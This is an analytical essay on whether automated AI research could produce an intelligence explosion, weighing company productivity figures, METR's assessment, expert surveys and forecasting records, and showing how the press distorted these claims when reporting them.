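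Deliberate safety checks could also slow the loop, but delaying one model may slow research less than expected. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A legislator who wanted a waiting period to slow AI research as a whole would need to consider how companies could use their chips in the meantime.

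### Software and hardware together

A software-driven explosion would have to overcome any shortage of compute without new chips. But better AI can also help provide more chips, by designing them or by earning the money to buy them. More chips allow more experiments and more automated researchers, which improve the software further.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) use a mathematical model to track how much an improvement in each technology speeds up progress in the others. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, fast enough automation of both software and hardware R&D could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks resisted automation.

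Using the same approach, Cunningham and colleagues find that progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of its feedback loops add up to more than 1. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and two other loops have strengths of 0.2 each. In one, better AI pays for more training compute and data. In the other, it pays for more chips to run experiments and automated researchers. Together the three loops reach 1.1, so an explosion is possible even if the software loop is too weak to sustain one alone.

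It would probably slow an explosion, though. AI companies already spend some of their growing income on chips, but factories and power stations take years to build. The conditions that Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors derive are also for growth towards infinity in a finite time, a much more extreme outcome than years of advances arriving in months. They show that an explosion is possible under certain conditions, but nobody has measured whether real companies meet them.

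### How close AI companies are to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a 15% rise in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, concerns the software loop alone.

In the past, software efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, so the researchers assume that multiplying research effort by some factor eventually multiplies efficiency by the same factor. In past models, a 2.7-fold increase in computing power added about 6.5 points to the index, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must then make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% per point.

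To see how close companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold productivity gain. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

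The true figure for that period was probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only part of what research needs. But 9% is an average, and the latest points probably contributed more than the first. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff were reporting a twelvefold gain from their best internal model by October 2026, about double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity really had doubled, the loop would have crossed the 15% threshold unless the newer model scored at least five points more than Mythos 5.

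The reports are too unreliable to settle this. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. The twelvefold figure came from informal polls on Slack, and METR considered it very weak evidence.

### What the companies' figures measure

AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. This figure doesn't measure how useful the code is or how much time it saves, and AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would previously have bothered to write. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, discussed an earlier prediction that AI would write 90% of code and guessed that even that share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

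The code figure also covers only part of the work of building a leading model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into engineering (which includes writing code and overseeing training) and research. Engineers can produce much more code without the company finding good research ideas any faster.

Anthropic also reported that the amount of code each engineer added per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what that implied for research. Coding is only one step in a project. If it took half of an engineer's time, and the other half could not go any faster, even instant coding would only double the number of projects. An eightfold increase in code suggests that engineers now write more code per project, that AI also speeds up their other work, or both.

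In August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level supervision. This share is a closer measure of research automation, because it covers more than code and depends on who leads the work. AI took part in over 90% of the company's R&D work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), so most of its contribution was still assistance.

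But the 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done either. AI may have taken over the easiest quarter of the work, or work that was never a bottleneck. Delegation has spread quickly, from 1% in March, but the next 25% of the work may not be as easy to hand over.

OpenAI's figures from September 2026 describe how heavily its researchers use AI:

- **Spending.** The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth.
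- **Running time.** Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.
- **Experiments.** The number of experiments per researcher running them reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025.

An agent's working day isn't equivalent to a person's, because the agent may spend hours watching a training run or pursuing an idea that fails. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research will probably not keep up with these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. The company also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

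A journalist could accurately report the Anthropic figure as "AI now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development work", but would need a different kind of evidence to report that "AI has made research a quarter faster".

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The best evidence of an actual speed-up comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for 11 weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

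METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which included unreleased Anthropic models. On that index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. That share is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

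This is strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research substantially, mostly by assisting people. But a doubled pace falls well short of an intelligence explosion. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. The doubling may also partly reflect unusually slow progress before October 2025.

METR's result also bears on a dispute about how gains for individual researchers affect overall progress. When Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, the company estimated that AI would have to help them about ten times as much to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted this and guessed making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. In October, staff were reporting a twelvefold gain, probably an overestimate, and the overall pace had roughly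 doubled. That fits Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's estimate.

METR saw no major shortage of ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic removed that analysis from the published report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

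Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company had also published its own risk report in August, and that METR, which had seen more data, found that the public version understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

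OpenAI explains its own recent progress differently. Its measure of how well models predict text improved much faster in 2026. In a footnote to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The two companies may really differ, but the measures differ too. OpenAI's covers only pretraining, while the index METR used also reflects later training. METR's finding therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole industry.

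Better algorithms could explain how Anthropic sped up without its training compute growing faster. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI R&D comes from using compute more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. They cite estimates that this efficiency grows about threefold a year for pretraining, and between 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model.

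Such gains weaken the argument that progress must stop when training runs stop growing. They don't show that AI, rather than people, found the better algorithms, or that finding them took little compute. A company that uses most of its compute for experiments could train fairly small models and still run short of chips for research.

### Signs that an explosion had begun

A doubling of a capability index's growth rate isn't enough to show that an explosion has started. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies developed reasoning models and turned to reinforcement learning. People made those advances, so the same acceleration can come from a new technique as well as from automated research.

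The scale used to measure AI ability can also make progress appear to accelerate or hide a real acceleration. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale has equal units, so a rise from 140 to 150 points may be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 150 to 160. Tests also become too easy. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could conclude only that the model managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what its set of tasks could measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that METR's chart of task lengths might soon be obsolete.

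A convincing case would therefore combine several measurements. Most of those below come from proposals by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measurement | What would suggest that an explosion was starting | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability gains | It keeps multiplying, for example from twice the old pace to four times and then eight | A new training technique, or a scale with unequal units |
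| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability | It halves in weeks instead of months | Gains that work only on easy tests or only in very large models |
| Share of important technical advances that AI makes alone | AI makes most of the advances that go into each new model | Counting many small changes that add little |
| Research productivity gained per index point | Controlled trials put it well above 15%, and it stays there | Staff estimates of their own speed |
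| Size of useful experiments | Small tests keep predicting what works as the largest models grow | Success with one kind of improvement |
| Generation time | It falls from months to weeks, with large gains each time | Frequent releases of slightly changed models |

Knowing how R&D spending is split between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers would help interpret all of these. If the pace rose after a company bought three times as many chips, the cause might be the extra spending. If it kept rising while staff and compute stayed the same, AI would be a much more likely cause. Companies already have the data for this comparison, but outsiders can make it only if companies publish the figures or let auditors see them.

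## What specialists expect, and how forecasts affect the credibility of a warning

Outsiders see few of the AI companies' figures, so they judge a warning partly by what specialists expect. But some specialists estimate when AI will do all AI R&D, and others estimate how fast progress will be after that. Someone can be nearly sure of full automation by 2030 and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

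### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Eleven participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits.

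Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster progress would make every other danger worse. But in 16 interviews, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds such as limited compute, although only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.

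Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI R&D through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas would overcome. Participants from the leading companies regularly discussed the subject at work, and their managers encouraged them to. A doctoral student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

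Company researchers and academics both have reasons to misjudge AI progress. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and investors reward bold claims. Academics have less to gain from hype, but they have less contact with the newest systems and earn professional credit for criticism.

Participants were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Almost all favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. Their proposals included compulsory reports on how far companies had automated AI R&D and more information about the models they use internally. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep private any models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, and only four expected a public release.

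Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus, and 25 interviews could not establish one. Even in a random sample of 25, if 20 researchers held a view, the share of all specialists who hold it could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Their sample was not random, and only 14% of the people they invited took part. Researchers who have written about an intelligence explosion, or who were recommended by those who have, probably take the idea more seriously than most. The lead author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Anthropic's model Claude classified participants' positions on the main questions. The interviews are more useful for explaining why specialists disagree than for counting how many hold each view.

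### Larger surveys

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). In the 2016 survey, that date was 2061.

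The date moved from 2042 to 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task. Two similar questions should not produce answers 56 years apart, so neither date deserves much confidence. The sample has problems too. About 10% of the researchers invited took part, and AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The respondents also answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026.

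Neither question was about an intelligence explosion, but AI Impacts did ask about one in 2023, defining it by a more than tenfold acceleration of technological progress. Few researchers were highly confident in the idea. Of the 299 who answered, 9% called it "quite likely", while some of the others chose less confident answers without rejecting it.

A newer poll, by the news site Cybernews, asked 103 researchers in October 2026 when AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 26.2% thought it already was, 21.4% expected this within two years, and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Those in the first group may only mean that AI helps build its successors, so the poll does not show that a quarter of the researchers believe an intelligence explosion has begun.

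The way a researcher asks about a danger also affects how many people mention it. Portfolio describes a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Field and colleagues' participants had spent much of an hour discussing automated AI research before the interviewers asked them to compare its risks with others. A communicator who quotes "20 out of 25 researchers" should therefore say how the interviewers chose those researchers and what they asked them.

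### Two individual forecasts

In May 2026, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance of AI R&D without human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning that a leading AI model could train its own successor. His estimate for 2027 was only 30%, because he thinks AI research needs some creativity that AI had not yet clearly shown.

Clark's evidence comes mostly from engineering tests. In one, AI models try to make a small language model's training run as fast as possible. Anthropic's best result rose from a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold one in April 2026, whereas a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another test, AI agents adapted small models to particular tasks. The best agents' versions scored 25% to 28%, while human specialists' versions scored 51%. Clark concludes that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but says it is less clear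 how much of the research it can do.

He also says that if full automation has not happened by the end of 2028, he will take this as a sign of a fundamental deficiency in current methods. That seems too strong, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten, and the cause might be a short delay or a deliberate slowdown.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People might still choose which experiments to run, so this milestone could arrive well before full automation.

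In the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes these companies' engineers about twice as fast at coding. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April 2026.

Kokotajlo's simple model tracks the speed-up minus one, so a tool that gives no help scores zero. He estimates that this score doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Going from a twofold to a 20-fold speed-up raises the score from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, and for the faster doubling time that Anthropic's staff surveys suggest.

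| Speed-up in coding today | Months to the milestone if the gain doubles every 3.5 months | If it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 23 | 33 |
| 2-fold | 15 | 21 |
| 4-fold | 9 | 13 |

Uncertainty about how much AI helps today can therefore move the forecast by well over a year. Brendan Halstead, another member of the project, thought its full model was overconfident and lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All the group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, a condition the group had not previously made clear.

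### Why specialists read the same evidence differently

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automated AI R&D in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that preparations should begin now. They disagreed widely about its likelihood, and often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed.

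The workshop report describes four such ideas. The table's last column applies each to METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had become roughly twice as fast.

| Model | What happens as AI takes over research | How its supporters might explain a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Improvements build on one another, and faster progress soon removes the bottlenecks | The feedback loop has started |
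| Fizzle | Automation continues, but each improvement contributes too little to the next | The gain is real but will level off |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and overall progress has to wait for the others | AI has done the easy part, and the remaining tasks will now set the pace |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | Progress may stay fast, with people still at the centre of it |

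Each side can also explain away evidence against its forecast. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress take this as a sign that it lacks general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame the software connecting it to the computer. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, people who expect fast progress think this will help automate the rest. Sceptics reply that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

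Evidence can change minds only if the two sides expected different things. Suppose one theory gave a 90% chance that AI would lead a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work by August 2026, and a rival theory gave an 80% chance. If it happened, someone who had thought the theories equally likely should favour the first by only 53% to 47%.

Toner and colleagues suggest a more revealing test: whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work. They would under the expanding-pie model, but under the explosion model people would soon have nothing left to do. Field and colleagues got another test from a researcher at a large technology company, who would take an explosion more seriously if AI became better at judging research ideas, even in areas outside its training.

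### The forecasting record

Past forecasts can help an audience decide whom to believe. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

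Some of the errors were very large. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the rate had already reached $100 billion a year by July.

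Other forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of their median forecasts were close. The group expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Its one large error was a forecast 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Todd's headline therefore fits some groups of forecasters better than others.

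The revisions to *AI 2027* are easy to misread because not all of its authors expected events to happen on the dates in the story. The scenario placed the full automation of coding in early 2027, as part of what the team considered the most likely course of events. Such a scenario can place an event earlier than its median date, the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for a similar milestone.

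The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. After news articles discussed the revised dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to address what they saw as common misunderstandings. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than he had thought.

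By mid-2026, the group judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace in the story. That is impressive for such an aggressive scenario, but some predictions were less accurate than the average suggests. In the story, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together, which had apparently not happened. The group's largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown according to the survey the group used to measure it.

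These results are a good reason to take forecasts of early automation more seriously. They are much weaker evidence on whether an explosion would follow, because only the part of *AI 2027* set before its explosion can be checked so far. A forecaster can extend the trend in coding scores correctly and still be wrong about the effects of AI doing all the research, which has never happened.

The errors Todd found are also less independent than they look. He attributes many of his own to misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued, so several forecasts failed for the same reason.

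However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were correct, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. This is a good challenge to predictions of sudden upheaval throughout society, but a weaker one to predictions about the speed of AI research, which could accelerate before most workplaces change.

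### Warnings with and without dates

A dated warning gives people a deadline for preparing, but they can also see when it turns out to be wrong. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than people and radiologists would no longer be needed. The profession is still growing. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Townhall, uses the failed prediction to argue against strict AI regulation.

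Hinton gives two reasons for his mistake. Cheaper scans led hospitals to perform more of them, and he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who did nothing but read scans. Neither reason bears on whether people could lose control of AI, but a listener who remembers only that Hinton was wrong may discount his later warnings. People can also easily misjudge AI research the way he misjudged the profession, by treating one task, coding, as the whole job.

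Vague warnings are hard to prove wrong, but they are also hard to evaluate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This may honestly describe an uncertain danger, but nobody can say in which year the warning would have proved wrong, or whether "meaningful" implies 5% or 50%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes a more specific prediction from Dario Amodei, that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He risked being visibly wrong, because his audience can check the prediction at the end of 2027.

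Forecasters can also publish their own failures. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can see which forecasts failed and why, and judge the next set accordingly. A campaign that warned of an intelligence explosion could keep a similar public record.

If a company announced that AI now does all its research, six months would be too soon to tell whether an intelligence explosion would follow. If outsiders had noticed nothing unusual by then, critics would probably still say that events had refuted the idea. In Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold speed-up, which takes about 17 months, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast as before after six months, and about 2.7 times as fast after a year. Even METR's estimate for Anthropic, which drew on internal data, was too imprecise to distinguish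 between those two speeds.

The effects of an acceleration could also stay inside the company for some time. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether AI that had mastered AI research would quickly become good at other work. If it did not, most people would notice any effect only after a delay.

Advocates could not use these explanations indefinitely. If AI had done all of a company's research for 18 months, with a steady supply of chips, and progress had not even doubled in speed, the tenfold forecast would have failed at that company, and the case for a software-driven explosion would be much weaker. Advocates need to commit to such a test in advance, because afterwards they could always blame a newly discovered bottleneck.

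### Rewriting a warning

The warning "An intelligence explosion is coming by 2028" gives no probability and doesn't distinguish full automation from an explosion. Even given Clark's expectations, the date is probably too early. If full automation arrived at the end of 2028 and a tenfold speed-up took another 18 months, the explosion would come in mid-2030.

The speaker could combine Clark's 60% with an estimate of what would happen next. For illustration, suppose this speaker gives a one-in-three chance that full automation would lead to a tenfold speed-up within 18 months. One third of 60% is 20%, so the chance of an explosion by mid-2030 is about one in five. An explosion by the end of 2028 would require automation by about mid-2027, unless the speed-up came sooner. Clark gives only 30% for 2027, so the chance of meeting the original date is below 10%. The rewritten warning might be:

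> "If nobody deliberately slows AI development, I think there is a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to develop its successor without human help. If that happens, I see a one-in-three chance that AI progress becomes ten times as fast within 18 months. That makes about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by mid-2030. I would raise my estimate if the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability began to halve every few weeks, and lower it if human researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work. I would abandon it if AI had done all of a leading company's research for 18 months, with plenty of chips, and had not even doubled the speed of progress there."

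The first condition matters because a successful warning could prevent the event it predicts. If governments agreed to slow down in 2027 and no explosion followed, the forecast would not have failed. The condition could also become an excuse, so the speaker should say what counts as a slowdown. For example, a binding limit on training would count, but a company's six-week delay would not.

The one-in-three estimate is the weakest number in the statement, and the speaker would have to defend it with evidence about returns to research and possible shortages. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the abstract danger behind it. The same is true of indicators of an explosion. A company might halve the compute it needs for one set of coding problems while its other research hardly got faster, so the speaker should revise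 the estimate only if several measures moved together.

Few broadcasters would read out the whole statement, so a version for the evening news could keep the probability and the condition: "If AI companies carry on at full speed, there is perhaps a one-in-five chance that by mid-2030 AI will be improving ten times as fast as it is now." The full statement could go on the speaker's website, with a date for reviewing it.

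## How the public and the press respond to the message

Editors and translators may change a carefully worded warning, and busy readers may misread it. A campaign can measure the warning's effects in four ways. Reach is the number of people who come across the message, understanding is whether they can say afterwards what it claimed, belief is whether they think it is true, and action is what they do next, such as contacting a legislator. These measures can give very different results. For example, a video can reach millions of people who misunderstand it, and readers can believe a warning without acting on it.

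### How the September warning changed in the press

Chan and colleagues worded their main claim cautiously, writing that preliminary evidence "suggests" an explosion "could" happen. They were also exact about code, reporting that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved had risen to over 80% by May 2026. But their abstract, the part of a paper that journalists are most likely to read, already broadens this claim, stating that AI systems now write most of the code "inside the companies that build them". The 80% figure covers only Anthropic, and the statements they quote from OpenAI and Google describe widespread use of AI without giving a share of code.

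Stan, who covered the paper for The Next Web on the day it came out, kept both "could" and "share of approved code", and said the data came from Anthropic. The subheading above that passage was "AI already writes most of the code". Olson, at Axios, left out the code figure and changed "could" to "will". Olson also mentioned a scenario in which a year's worth of advances would take weeks, but did not say that it starts from full automation.

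Two Romanian news sites and one Russian site picked up the Guardian's report: Digi24, in *„Nașii” AI avertizează asupra unei „explozii a inteligenței”*; HotNews.ro, in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*; and MK, in *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026). All three repeated the statement that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible, and MK included the authors' admission that the effects are uncertain. But all three reported Anthropic as saying that AI now produces 80% of *its own* code.

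Saying that AI writes 80% of the code a company approves is different from saying that AI writes 80% of its own code. The approved code includes the company's products and internal tools, whereas an AI model consists mainly of numbers that training adjusts and nobody writes line by line. A reader who hears that AI writes 80% of its own code may well picture a program rewriting itself with hardly anyone involved. Anthropic's figure for work that AI did with only high-level supervision was much lower, at 26%.

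The wording had begun to lose accuracy months earlier. When Anthropic published the code figure in June, HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* and Chinese reporter 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* correctly described it as code merged into Anthropic's codebase. But Stan's (2026) *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* used the ambiguous "its code" in the headline and the accurate "Anthropic's production code" in the summary. The English "its" could refer to the company or the AI, whereas in the Romanian and Russian sentences the code belongs to the AI.

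Accurate figures can also appear under an alarming headline. The South Korean reporter 정 (2026) correctly defined both of Anthropic's figures in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, whose headline refers to a threat to humanity. But 정 also wrote that the researchers judged that AI could take over most months-long R&D projects within two years, when they had mentioned only "tentative extrapolations".

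| Report | How certain an explosion sounded | What became of the 80% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | It "could" happen | Code that Anthropic approved; in the abstract, most code at AI companies |
| Stan, September | It "could" happen | Approved code, under a broader subheading |
| Olson | It "will" follow once AI can automate its own improvement; doubts further down | Left out |
| Digi24, HotNews.ro and MK | It is possible | 80% of AI's own code |
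| 정 | It could follow if current trends continue | Approved code |

Translation can lose the idea altogether. In MK's version of the paper's most quoted sentence, the window for action may close once an "information explosion" begins. A Russian reader could reasonably take that as a warning about too much data.

Companies simplify their own figures too. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reported a December speech by Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region. Sellitto said Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code by the end of 2025, whereas the written report gave over 80% for May 2026. Both could be true, but they imply different speeds. He also presented the 26% as the share of "the process of building a new model" that Claude led, which sounds closer to an AI designing its successor than a share of all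 R&D work does. He then said that, without intervention, models might train the next generation with no human oversight as early as 2027.

An accurate version of the message can be short. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80% of their code but have to check it line by line, because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work. Mentioning the developers makes it harder to picture a machine rewriting itself. In GovAI's short summary of the September paper, Chan and colleagues instead led with the 26% figure.

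The phrase "intelligence explosion" was in the news well before September. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used it as a headline in May. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that AI models were showing forms of autonomy "associated with the early stages of an intelligence explosion", though no one has observed an explosion and so no one knows what its early stages look like. In November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) described recursive self-improvement as AI more or less building itself, "leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities". A listener who learns the term this way will think that anyone who accepts recursive self-improvement also expects an explosion, but specialists disagree about whether one leads to the other.

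### What officials took from earlier warnings

Officials can change a warning as they pass it on. The researchers and executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction said that reducing the risk from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had said how much attention the risk deserved without saying how large it was.

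Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Guterres also presented the 2023 statement as the uniform view of experts, who were deeply divided. They analysed the assumptions behind predictions about AGI and didn't test how audiences respond to scientists' warnings, so their study can't show whether the statement changed anyone's mind.

The press made a similar change, according to Morris (2026) in *VET*. Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, notes that some signatories may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, but headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. Morris offers a scheme for sorting statements about AI by their positivity, the assumed capability of AI and the expected speed of its development. The scheme doesn't measure public opinion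 on any of these.

Some officials have encountered the idea of an explosion more directly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. For a campaign about government policy, one such reader may matter more than many ordinary readers, though reading a scenario doesn't mean accepting it. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. The idea has therefore reached official Chinese discussion, though it may not have reached the Chinese public or changed Chinese policy.

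### Millions of views for *AI 2027*

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, turned *AI 2027* into a YouTube video in 2025. The non-profit expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million, and people had watched it for 1.4 million hours in total.

The video's 8.9 million views lasted about nine and a half minutes on average, or 29% of its length, so many viewers never saw how the story ended. The average view was still far longer than the time most people spend on a news item about AI policy. The video cost about $160,000, including some 450 hours of staff time. That is less than two cents per view, or 11 cents per hour watched.

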